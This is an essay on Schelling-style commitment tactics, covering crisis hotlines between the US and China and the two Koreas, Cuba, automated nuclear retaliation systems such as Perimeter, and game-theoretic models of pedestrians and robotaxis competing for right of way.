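On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US government said the balloon had been spying, while China said it was a civilian weather balloon that had strayed off course. Immediately after the shootdown, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, according to the Pentagon statement in Philstar's *China refused call with Pentagon chief on day of balloon downing* (2023).

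Austin wanted to explain the decision and calm things down, while China wanted to register its objection to the use of force. A defence ministry spokesman, quoted by The Washington Times (2023), said that the United States had failed to create "a proper atmosphere" for the two militaries to talk.

China's refusal looks much more like a protest than an attempt to shift the burden. China said it was responding to something the United States had just done, and the refusal came too late to influence what happened to the balloon. To leave the Americans with the choice of whether to cause a clash, Chinese leaders would have had to state their position and stop taking calls before the fighter took off.

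Indecision may still explain the first few hours. China published its reason five days after the request and two days after the Pentagon had revealed the refusal, so officials could have decided on that reason later. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) explains that a 2008 agreement gives each side 48 hours or more to respond to a request for a call. David Sedney, who negotiated the agreement for the Pentagon, said that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings. When the Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff promised to call back once their leaders were ready, but did not. In March 2009, after Chinese vessels had surrounded an American surveillance ship, nobody answered the phone, and officials from the two militaries did not speak until about 24 hours later.

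People who can chat about a holiday but not about a confrontation probably lack the authority to discuss it. A record of when the request reached Wei, whom he consulted and when he refused would help to show whether a lack of authority was also the problem in 2023. If he refused within minutes, citing the attack on the balloon, that would suggest he was protesting. If his staff spent two days waiting for instructions, the published reason would look more like one found afterwards.

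Direct contact between the defence chiefs took more than a year to resume. Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, refused to meet Austin in June 2023 while the United States kept him under sanctions. The Americans did not lift the sanctions, and China removed Li from office that October. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November to restore high-level military contacts, and Austin spoke to the next minister, Dong Jun, in April 2024. The United States had kept asking for talks, but China resumed them without getting the concession it had demanded.

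### The Korean hotlines

North and South Korea have several telephone lines for routine contact and emergencies. Officials normally call at fixed times each day, so the South finds out within hours if the North has stopped answering.

The best candidate for a concession won by silence dates from June 2020, but South Korea promised the concession before North Korea went silent. Asia Economy's *Six Cases of Inter-Korean Direct Phone Line Disconnection* reports that the North announced it would cut every line to the South, including the one between the two leaders. It was angry about activists in the South who sent propaganda leaflets across the border by balloon. The government in Seoul promised to ban the leaflets on 4 June, within hours of a threatening statement by Kim Yo-jong, the sister of the North's leader, Kim Jong-un. The North's threats may well have worked, but it did not cut the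 lines until 9 June. The South Korean parliament passed the ban that December, although the Constitutional Court struck it down in 2023.

A year later, North Korea achieved less by not answering. The two sides restored the lines in July 2021, but the North stopped answering again in early August. It blamed joint military exercises by South Korea and the United States, according to Lee Ji-eun in *Ministry of Unification*. The exercises went ahead anyway. In October, the North began answering again, and the military lines and the ship-to-ship channel came back into use, according to Asia Economy's *North and South Korea, Military and Commercial Communication Lines Normal*. The North's stated reason and its return to the lines both suggest that the silence was a protest.

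The current silence began in April 2023 and has lasted far longer. In December of that year, Kim Jong-un declared an end to dialogue with the South and called it the "main enemy". Pietrewicz (2026), in *Lee Jae-myung's Inter-Korean Policy*, traces the change to Kim's failed 2019 summit with Donald Trump. The North's leaders concluded that talking to Seoul would not help them reach an agreement with Washington, and that closer ties with a democratic, capitalist neighbour could threaten their rule.

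Leaders who have followed a declared policy for years have already made up their minds. If Pietrewicz is right, they are also not really bargaining. They resemble the person in Schelling's example who turns off a hearing aid because they like things as they are. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, points out that Schelling's tactics assume a disagreement over which outcome to choose, but enemies may also disagree about whether to negotiate at all.

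South Korea has also responded in opposite ways to North Korea's silence on the hotline. Under President Yoon Suk-yeol, it suspended a military agreement with the North in 2024 and resumed propaganda broadcasts across the border. It stopped the broadcasts in June 2025 under his successor, Lee Jae-myung, who had promised during his campaign to restore the hotline (The Star's *South Korea presidential candidate Lee says to restore hotline with North Korea*, 2025). The change of president explains this reversal better than the unanswered calls do, since the North wasn't answering under Yoon either.

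### The mine explosion of September 2026

By June 2026, Lee was saying that every channel to the North had been cut, including the emergency hotlines (Xinhua's *S. Korea says all communication channels with DPRK cut off*, 2026). On 21 September, a mine exploded in the Demilitarized Zone, the strip of land between the two countries, and injured three South Korean soldiers. South Korea and the UN Command, the US-led force that oversees the armistice, investigated jointly and blamed mines that they said the North had deliberately planted south of the border line (The Korea Herald's *UN chief calls for restoration of inter-Korean communication channels amid DMZ tensions*, 2026). The North denied responsibility.

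South Korean leaders then took different tones. The military demanded an apology on 30 September, and the next day Lee called the explosion an "unfortunate accident" and appealed for dialogue (Bahk's *Seoul pushes for dialogue with NK, but gov't speaks in different tones*, 2026). On 22 October, the defence ministry said the two sides were relying on public statements because the military hotlines were dead (Xinhua's *S. Korea urges DPRK to return to dialogue*, 2026). The next day, South Korea formally proposed talks on the exact position of the border, the hotlines and ways to prevent accidental clashes. It was also willing to include the UN Command (Park's *S. Korea proposes military talks with N. Korea over border conflict issue*, 2026).

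The NK News reporter Jeongmin Kim (2026), in *Seoul's demand for mine apology derailed push for North Korea talks*, cites several informed sources who said that the North's military had nevertheless been in contact with the UN Command about holding talks on the explosion and the border. These would have been the two sides' first face-to-face talks since 2019. The sources said the effort stalled after Seoul publicly demanded an apology.

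A Korean-language article, Kim Na-ri's *韓 '지뢰 사과' 요구 이후 유엔사·북한군 회담 무산* (2026), adds that the UN Command declined to comment on whether the demand had stopped the talks. The Command also would not tell NK News whether it agreed that the North had planted the mine on purpose. If the sources are right, the South's public demand did more than the dead hotlines to prevent a conversation.

The North's contact with the UN Command is evidence against indecision as the reason for its silence, since it shows that the North's military could discuss the border when its leaders allowed it to. The North may have ended that contact partly in protest. When António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called in November for the two Koreas to restore communications, Kim Yo-jong accused him of prejudice (IANS's *North Korea rejects UN chief's call for inter-Korean dialogue after mine blast*, 2026). But by then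 the North had ignored the South's calls for more than three years, so the dispute over the mine cannot explain all of the silence.

The South did not hold the last clear chance, because the North's soldiers could still hold their fire or stay away from the line. The South's proposal of safety measures is therefore weak evidence that the North was shifting the burden here as well. Better evidence would be North Korean orders showing that commanders expected the South's patrols to pull back because nobody could call, or an offer to reopen the communication lines in return for a specific concession.

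### Cuba and the first hotline

President Kennedy left the next move to his opponent in October 1962 without cutting off contact. After discovering Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, he announced on 22 October that the US Navy would stop ships carrying weapons to the island. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had to decide whether the ships would proceed, and he could avoid a confrontation at sea by ordering them to turn round. Kennedy could also still back down, and he let a Soviet tanker through on 25 October.

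The tactic worked before the Americans realized it. The historian Michael Dobbs showed in *One Minute to Midnight* (2008) that the ships carrying missiles had turned back on 23 October, a day before the blockade took effect. Kennedy's advisers heard the news on 24 October and believed the ships had stopped at the last moment.

Other messages were just as slow. A long letter from Khrushchev on 26 October took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in full. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, recalled in his memoir that a Western Union messenger collected his coded telegrams by bicycle. On 27 October, a second Soviet message set tougher terms, and American officials wondered whether Khrushchev was still in control. The next day, Khrushchev had his acceptance of a settlement read on the radio because he feared an ordinary message would arrive too late.

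The blockade could stop more missiles from reaching Cuba but could not remove the ones already there. Removing them took a bargain that included a private American promise to withdraw missiles from Turkey. Kennedy would not have made that promise in public, so an ultimatum followed by silence could not have produced the same settlement.

In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow, which opened that August. It used teleprinters instead of telephones so that leaders would have a written text and time to think before they replied.

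Schelling favoured such links, though he had explained how a bargainer can gain by cutting one. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which he wrote with Morton Halperin, discusses how enemies might communicate in an emergency, and *Arms and Influence* describes the hotline as a way to improvise arms control in a crisis. These views are consistent because the tactic works only if the other side gets the news in time. If a warning takes 12 hours to arrive, a captain who will reach the blockade in 10 hours will get it too late.

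Much of the danger in a nuclear crisis is unrelated to winning concessions. *The Strategy of Conflict* includes a chapter on how each side might attack only because it fears that the other is about to. If a radar operator in Moscow mistakes a flock of geese for American bombers, the United States gains nothing from being unreachable. The tactic also stops being attractive when both sides can use it, because both may cut themselves off at once.

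### Do hotlines help?

The Washington–Moscow link proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet leadership that US carrier aircraft were on their way to investigate, so that nobody would mistake them for an attack. Two days later, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance into Syria. In response, Johnson moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

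A hotline cannot make anyone answer, and it gives each side the option of refusing a call. After the balloon incident, Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, accused China of opening and closing channels to show pleasure or displeasure. Fortune's article also describes Chinese suspicion that Americans use hotlines to avoid the consequences of their own provocations. On that view, answering Austin's call would have been a small concession. Better equipment would not change this, but an agreement to exchange basic facts, such as whether a crew is alive, might make answering less of a concession.

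It is hard to tell from the historical record how many clashes hotlines have prevented. Leaders tend to use them when a crisis is already serious, so crises with hotline calls may look worse than those without, even if the calls helped. Rivals who agree to install a line may also be the ones most anxious to avoid war. The Korean lines have been cut and restored several times, which seems to allow a fairer comparison because the border is the same. But the North usually cuts them when relations are already deteriorating, so more clashes while the lines were down would not show that the loss of contact had caused them.

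## Retaliation that no one can call off

A leader who stays reachable in a crisis can still leave the last clear chance to the other side by setting up a response he cannot stop. In 1959, Khrushchev warned Averell Harriman, a former US ambassador to Moscow, against using force to stay in Berlin. He said that if the Americans sent tanks, the tanks would burn and "our rockets will fly automatically". According to *The Art of Commitment*, his colleagues around the table then chorused "automatically". Harriman was in the room with Khrushchev, but Khrushchev was claiming that talking to him would make no difference.

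Schelling doubted that the United States should rely on performances of this kind. Khrushchev may not have had any missiles that could reach Washington at the time. A government that has to appear responsible cannot seem impulsive forever, and Schelling thought that one spending $50 billion a year on defence could afford a better way to convince its enemies. He still thought such declarations could have some effect. At the start of the Cuban crisis, Kennedy promised a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union for any nuclear missile launched from the island. This seemed to contradict Kennedy's policy of keeping responses in proportion, but Schelling believed that the statement itself must have made all-out war somewhat more likely if a missile had exploded.

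The bigger difficulty is that an opponent will expect a leader to reconsider before ruining his own country. Schelling's answer was a commitment that the leader could not reverse. Schelling mentions French commentators who proposed putting their country's nuclear force beyond civilian control by law. But a government in a crisis might ignore its own law, and a machine would be harder to stop.

### Doomsday machines, imagined and real

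Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, described an extreme version of this idea in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined spending perhaps $10 billion on a device that could destroy all human life, burying it deep underground and connecting it to a computer with sensors all over the United States. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set the device off. Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. His doomsday machine did well on the first four, but nobody could control it, and a single failure would kill everyone. He did not recommend building it.

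The Soviet Union developed a less extreme system, known as Perimeter or the Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders. Well-protected command rockets would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the remaining missiles. Former officials disagree about what would have launched the command rockets.

*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, contains some of the most detailed testimony. In December 1992, General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told Hines that a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger the rockets, so nobody would need to push a button. He added that the system was off and was meant to be activated only in a crisis.

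Nine months later, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov told Hines that his team had designed the automatic trigger. Two senior officials approved it, but Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of Korobushin himself. Hines and colleagues summarize Surikov as concluding that the trigger "was never realized". The records of both conversations are based on notes rather than recordings.

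Rijmenants (2010) summarises an interview in which Vitalii Kataev, a former Central Committee adviser, described the Dead Hand as one of two ways to launch the command rockets. The rockets could therefore have existed without it.

Other accounts give people the final decision. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, drew on conversations with Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on nuclear command systems. On this account, the system worked in four steps:

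1. A senior official switched it on during a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they found any, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership.
4. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a single man with Perimeter's launch button, whereas the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) mentions three officers. If either account is right, Perimeter was only partly automatic. Whoever was on duty could still have refused to launch, although nobody could have ordered them to stop.

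### A secret deterrent

The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an American attack. A president who had never heard of it might have hoped to prevent retaliation by killing the Soviet leadership. Yarynich called the secrecy "utter stupidity", according to West Hawaii Today (2012). When Thompson told James Woolsey, a former CIA director, about the system, Woolsey replied that he hoped to God the Soviets had been more sensible than that (ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*).

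*The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (The Dish, 2009) quotes Thompson's two explanations for the secrecy. Soviet officials worried that the Americans would find a way to disable Perimeter if they knew about it. They had also built it to restrain themselves. Korobushin said that satellites could detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact, but that radar would not confirm it until about 14 minutes before. Leaders who feared losing their missiles would have had to decide within those 14 minutes. If they trusted Perimeter to retaliate after their deaths, they could wait to see whether the warning was false. Only the Soviet leaders needed to know about the system for it to restrain them in this way.

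Announcing an automatic system would not have been enough, because the Americans would also have had to believe in it. The best proof would have been to show them how it worked, which could have helped them disable it.

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested how people might respond to a credible automatic threat. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other a computer would. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that the order was real.

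In the first study, 800 members of the public put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher when a computer would decide whether to launch. The share who strongly opposed defying the threat rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. A second study of about 1,060 people left out the statement that the computer would have the final say, because a real system might include an override. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

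Schwartz and Horowitz then gave the second version to 117 members of the British parliament. The MPs estimated the chance of a strike at about 39 percent whether or not the threat was automatic, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automatic one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when nobody could reason with the computer, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify. These were survey answers, and a real government would not have started with proof that the system was switched on.

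In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz warn that an aggressor could use such a system to protect a conquest. Perimeter, by contrast, was built to retaliate after a nuclear attack on Soviet territory.

### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain passes on the prime minister's decision about retaliation without automating it. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of the country's four nuclear missile submarines, and each submarine carries its copy in a safe. A commander is to open the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. The options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, using the commander's own judgement and joining an ally's forces. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

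The letters allow an order to survive the loss of contact, but they do not commit Britain to retaliate, since a prime minister may have written "do nothing". They can deter an attack without anyone outside knowing what they contain because, as with the buyer's final offer, even a low probability of disaster can be enough if the disaster is bad enough. Secrecy about the orders therefore weakens deterrence much less than secrecy about Perimeter's existence does, and it strengthens deterrence if the order is not to retaliate.

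### Chess with a chance of disaster

A threat can also work without making disaster certain. Schelling illustrates this in *Arms and Influence* with a version of chess that has a fourth outcome, "disaster", in which both players pay a fine so heavy that each would rather have lost. Disaster happens as soon as one player's queen and the other player's knight have both crossed the centre line.

If both players know the rule and play sensibly, disaster never happens. Once Black's queen is across the line, White can cause disaster only by moving a knight across too. White has the last clear chance to avoid it and will not make that move on purpose, so the threat works as well as a rule forbidding the move would.

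Schelling then changes the rule. When a queen and an opposing knight are both across, the referee rolls a die. A one means disaster for both players, and any other number lets the game continue. The referee rolls again after every further move until someone withdraws. The chance of surviving one roll is 5/6, or about 83 percent, and it falls to (5/6)⁴, or about 48 percent, over four rolls.

White might now cross the line to frighten Black into withdrawing. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in Chicken, with 4 for making the other player withdraw, 2 for giving way and 0 for disaster. If White keeps the knight at home, White gets 2. If White crosses and survives the first roll, there are two possibilities:

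- Black withdraws and White gets 4.
- Black stays, the referee rolls again, and White withdraws if the game is still going. White then gets 2.

If Black withdraws with probability *s*, White's expected payoff from crossing is 5/6 × [4*s* + 5/6 × 2(1 − *s*)], which exceeds 2 when *s* is above about 31 percent. Under the original rule, crossing would have given White 0 for certain.

If White crosses and both survive the roll, Black faces the same calculation. Black can withdraw and get 2, or stay for another turn, hoping that White will withdraw. Each player can reasonably believe that the other is more than 31 percent likely to withdraw, but they can both be wrong, and disaster becomes more likely the longer they both stay.

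Nobody has a clear last chance in this version. After each safe roll, either player can still withdraw, but neither knows whether the next roll will be a one. Disaster can happen without anyone choosing it, which is why a player can credibly threaten it. White would never choose certain disaster but might well accept a one-in-six chance of it. A one is a disaster for both players, so White cannot frighten Black without taking the same risk.

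### Errors, limits and late surrenders

An automatic system meant to make retaliation certain might also retaliate when there has been no attack, if its sensors make mistakes. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a computer error and did not report it to his superiors. American systems were unreliable too. In 1979, William Odom, a White House official, argued against launching missiles in response to electronic warnings because the warning systems were "just not good enough" (National Security Archive (2019)).

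Perimeter would probably not have responded to Petrov's false alarm, because its sensors were meant to detect explosions rather than launches. Keeping it switched off outside a crisis would also have reduced the risk of a mistaken launch, which adds up over time. A system with a 1 percent chance of firing by mistake each year would have about a 33 percent chance of doing so within 40 years. But a crisis can last a long time. Kataev told Hines that his department had regarded the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and organised night shifts. If the leadership had taken the same view, it might have left Perimeter on for years.

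Even if the sensors work perfectly, the designers may set the limits badly. Kahn's machine would not respond to four nuclear bombs, so an enemy could use four without triggering it. With a lower limit, a single accidental or terrorist explosion could more easily set it off. In Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario, the computer would launch a nuclear weapon if it detected NATO strike aircraft in operation, so one commander who misunderstood an order could cause a nuclear attack that neither side wanted.

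The other side may also surrender too late. Suppose the aircraft take off and NATO recalls them ten minutes later. Putin could accept the recall, but a computer might already have launched the missile. An override would help only if someone used it in time, and it would weaken the threat, because NATO could then hope that Putin would use it. In Schelling's second chess game, a player can still withdraw after any safe roll, but neither side can withdraw once an automatic launch has begun.

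Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need its own automated response system. They feared that new weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, would leave too little time for people to order retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz note that few scholars favour automating the decision to launch. Their studies also suggest that explicit nuclear threats, whether automated or not, can backfire, since they increased the British public's support for military spending and reduced its support for nuclear disarmament.

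### Commitments to human control

China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have made policy commitments to limit automation in nuclear command, according to *Out of the Loop*. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, which inherited Perimeter, is not among the four countries. Thompson said in 2009 that Perimeter was still in place, at a lower level of alert.

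On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have ratified the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine had boycotted the conference (95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026)).

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments still need to turn human launch authority from a broad political principle into practical safeguards. A promise that a person will make the final decision does not specify how much of that person's information comes from a machine. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) explains that American early-warning systems already use partly automated technology to detect and track possible launches. AI could change how these systems process and present what they find. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's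 *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to review its systems for such risks.

Perimeter as Yarynich described it might satisfy a promise of human control, because officers in the bunker would make the final decision. But they would have to rely on the system's sensor readings after losing contact with everyone who could tell them whether the readings were right.

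## Robotaxis that always stop

An automatic deterrent is designed so that nobody can call it off, whereas engineers usually program robotaxis (driverless taxis) to stop whenever they can. This protects pedestrians, but it also leaves the robotaxi with the last clear chance to avoid a collision in almost every encounter. In the Chicken game, a driver who is certain that the other will yield can go straight without having to give up control or look away. Likewise, a pedestrian can step out, watch the car, and jump back if it doesn't slow down.

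Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, calculate the distances at which only the car can prevent a collision with a pedestrian. A car moving at speed *v* needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*μg*) to stop, where *t* is the reaction time, *μ* the friction between tyres and road, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. A pedestrian who takes time *s* to react and then crosses a path of width *w* at speed *u* can get clear only if the car is at least *v*(*s* + *w*/*u*) away. Camara and Fox call the range between these two distances the trust zone.

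Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second on a dry road, with *μ* at 0.7. A pedestrian who takes a second to react and then walks two metres at 1.1 metres per second needs the car to be at least 28 metres away to get clear. A human driver who reacts in one second needs 17 metres to stop, while a computer that reacts in a fifth of a second needs only 9. If someone steps out 12 metres in front of the car, a computer can stop in time but a human driver cannot. Faster reactions prevent collisions, but they also let people step out closer to the car without being hit.

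A robotaxi can't copy the motorist who avoids a policeman's eye, either. As Templeton (2019) points out in *How's how robocars might drive in the most chaotic of cities*, its sensors cover every direction all the time, and its logs show whether it could have stopped.

### Millard-Ball's crosswalk game

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to predict how people would behave around such cars. The argument runs as follows:

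1. A pedestrian at a crossing can go at once and risk a collision, or wait for the car to pass.
2. The driver can yield or keep going.
3. The pedestrian judges how likely the driver is to keep going from local custom and from the chance that the driver is drunk or distracted.
4. The pedestrian has far more to lose, so even a small chance is a good reason to wait, with or without the right of way.
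5. If a computer that obeys the law replaces the driver, the pedestrian crosses and the car stops.

The payoffs from the Chicken game show how sharp this change could be. Suppose a collision is worth −1,000 to the pedestrian instead of 0, and let *p* be the probability that the car doesn't stop. Waiting gives the pedestrian 3 − *p* and crossing gives 4 − 1,004*p*, so crossing is better only if *p* is below about 1 in 1,000. If one human driver in 100 would fail to stop but only one robotaxi in a million would, the pedestrian does better to wait for human drivers and cross in front of robotaxis.

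The pedestrian also has to know which kind of car is coming, an assumption that The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* highlights. With the same numbers, a pedestrian who couldn't tell the two kinds apart should keep waiting until more than 90 percent of cars were driverless. But today's robotaxis are easy to recognise because many carry large sensors on the roof, so people can treat them differently even while they are rare.

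Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three futures that Millard-Ball considered. Pedestrians might take over city centres, with cars dropping people off at the edge. Governments might put up fences and fine people for crossing illegally. Or people might keep driving themselves, because a human driver can still make pedestrians wait. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball adds that driverless cars could worsen congestion by cutting in front of each other, since each could rely on the other to brake.

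### Sequential Chicken

Millard-Ball's pedestrian decides once, but real pedestrians and drivers watch each other approach and can change their minds. Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, modelled this as a series of Chicken games:

1. A car and a pedestrian move towards the same point along paths divided into squares.
2. On each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). They cannot steer, stop completely or send any other signal.
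3. Going slowly costs time. If both reach the meeting point together, each suffers a much larger loss.
4. If one slows down and the other does not, the dispute is over and the faster one goes first.
5. If both make the same choice, they are still level and play again from closer in.

The solution comes from working backwards from the last squares. In a simplified version, the one who yields loses a second, a collision is as bad as losing 100 seconds, and the two collide if they are still level after the last turn. Let *v* be the number of seconds each expects to lose if this turn leaves them level. If each slows down with probability (*v* − 1)/(2*v* − 1), neither can do better by choosing differently, and each expects to lose *v*²/(2*v* − 1). That loss becomes the value of *v* for the turn before.

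| Turns left | Chance that each slows down |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% |
| 9 | 7% |
| 8 | 22% |
| 7 | 34% |
| 6 | 42% |
| 5 | 46% |
| 1 | 50% |

The car and the pedestrian both start by holding firm and become more likely to yield as they get closer. They collide in about one encounter in 200. Fox and colleagues found that optimal play always carries some chance of a collision when position is the only signal of what each side intends. If the car removes that chance by always slowing down first, the pedestrian never has a reason to slow down, and the car loses every time. On a busy street it may hardly move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

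In the simplified version, however, the threat doesn't benefit the car. Each side expects to lose almost exactly one second, including the risk of a collision. If the car always yielded, it would also lose one second, and the pedestrian would lose nothing. Sometimes refusing to yield saves the car half a second on average, but the expected loss from collisions cancels that saving. Refusing could still be worthwhile if it taught people not to step out, but a model of a single encounter can't show that.

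### Milder penalties

Camara and Fox accept that programming a car to hit people occasionally would be unethical, and note that the law might treat a resulting death as murder. They propose replacing rare collisions with smaller, more frequent penalties. A car could sound its horn, spray water, show the offender on a video billboard or drive uncomfortably close. In the simplified version above, a penalty as unpleasant as losing three seconds would have to follow about one encounter in five. They also concede that it is unclear whether deliberately inflicting even minor harm on the public would be legal.

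Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, were the first to test the model with a real vehicle. They asked 27 people to walk across its path 20 times each. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to step on every floor tile so that they would walk slowly too. A researcher sat inside, holding down a switch that would stop the vehicle if released.

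The vehicle went first in 43 percent of the 572 recorded moments of conflict, so people did give way to it. They behaved as if a collision or near miss were only as bad as losing three seconds, which is not surprising with such a slow vehicle. The researcher had to make three emergency stops, and each time the pedestrian said afterwards that they had been testing the researcher on purpose and would have been less aggressive without the switch. This fits Millard-Ball's prediction well, but it is only three people. Soni and Fox did not test a vehicle that always yielded, so their results don't show how much refusing to yield helped their vehicle.

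### What happens on the road

Some people openly take advantage of robotaxis. Riley Rojas, a driver in Austin, Texas, said in a TikTok video that she goes ahead of Waymo cars even when it is not her turn, because she knows they will stop (InsideEVs, *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*). In September 2026, someone filmed a man jumping out from behind a pole in front of a Tesla Cybercab. Carscoops' *PSA* reports that the car stopped each time, and that a Jeep stuck behind it had to change lanes.

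These anecdotes show that exploitation happens, but not how often. Camara and Fox cite a questionnaire and a video study suggesting that pedestrians may take advantage of cautious vehicles once they understand them. There seem to be no public figures for how often people take the right of way from robotaxis. A useful study would compare how often this happens to robotaxis and to human drivers at the same junctions. Waymo's logs could probably supply the robotaxi counts.

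In 2025, Waymo made its cars drive less timidly. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at the company, told the Wall Street Journal that Waymo wanted them to be "confidently assertive", which was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive become disruptive. A Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck, for example, could now cross a double yellow line to get round it.

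*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) collects stories about the new driving style. Two Waymos changed lanes together in a tunnel. Another began to accelerate as soon as a pedestrian had walked past its front end. Police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn and got an apology from a Waymo employee through the car's speaker. These stories don't show whether people now cut in front of Waymos less often.

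The data on safety are better. When Bindley's article appeared, Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver, and the company reported 91 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had. By November 2026, the figure was 95 percent over 271 million miles, according to *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026). If Waymo calculated both figures in the same way, the reduction over the 171 million miles in between was about 97 percent.

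Serious crashes therefore don't seem to have become more common. But Waymo also expanded into new cities and made other software changes, so we can't tell from the totals what effect assertive driving had. A problem would probably show up sooner in near misses. The Austin Chronicle reports that by November 2025 the city's school district had counted 19 cases that school year of Waymos passing stopped school buses, once just after a child had crossed in front. That is a serious fault, but there is no evidence that the new driving style caused it.

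### Three robotaxis in a narrow street

In October 2026, pedestrians in Austin filmed a Waymo, a Cybercab and a robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox blocking one another. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) includes the video but gives no cause. A Chinese-language report, 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), adds that cars were parked on both sides of the street. The person filming said that the Waymo kept edging forward, while the Cybercab reversed to make room and went back and forth without ending the standoff.

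The same report blames the companies' separate software, which cannot coordinate across brands. That is plausible, but it is the outlet's interpretation, and the report does not quote any of the companies. If the account of the video is right, the Cybercab tried to yield but may not have had enough space on the narrow street. In Chicken, by contrast, a driver can always swerve. The vehicles' logs would show which manoeuvres each car's software evaluated and whether anyone was controlling the car remotely.

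Other standoffs had different causes. A few days later, a Waymo in Austin stopped nose to nose with a Cybercab while a second Waymo waited behind it. Alvarez quotes the Cybercab's passenger, who said the first Waymo had turned into the wrong lane, which is a driving mistake rather than a dispute over who should go first.

In December 2025, three Waymos blocked a steep street in San Francisco. *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025) reports that two of them had touched as one pulled out of a driveway, and that they were blocking the third. All three had the same operator, which is evidently not enough to prevent a standoff.

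### Would messages between cars help?

Radio messages could settle many disputes before either car has to brake. Two robotaxis that meet in a narrow street could draw lots to decide which goes first. With the Chicken payoffs, each would get 4 half the time and 2 otherwise, an average of 3. Without messages, each would average 8/3, and they would sometimes collide.

But a company might do better by ignoring messages. Suppose the rules require a robotaxi to yield to any car that doesn't answer, in case its radio has failed. A car that ignored every message would then always go first and get 4. Like Schelling's buyer at sea, it would gain by being unreachable. If every company did this, they would all get 8/3 again.

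The opposite rule, under which a silent car loses its priority, removes the incentive to go silent. The silent car gets 2, which is less than the 3 it would average by drawing lots. However, a car with a broken radio may not detect that it is supposed to wait, so the other must still be ready to stop. Human drivers don't send these messages, and the rule could hardly make them yield to every robotaxi.

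A car could also falsely report that it cannot reverse. The other car could sometimes check this with its cameras, and investigators could examine the logs afterwards. Regulators could compare how often each company's cars stop transmitting during disputes and on empty roads. Genuine radio faults should be about equally common in both. If they were much more common in disputes, regulators could ask the company to explain why.

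### Making other people give way

A robotaxi can assert itself without hitting anyone, for example by edging into a junction to show that it is about to go. This can be unsafe because the car can't reliably tell a person who is testing it from one who hasn't noticed it, and a blind pedestrian or a small child may not respond to the threat. Assertive driving makes more sense towards other drivers at low speed than towards people on foot.

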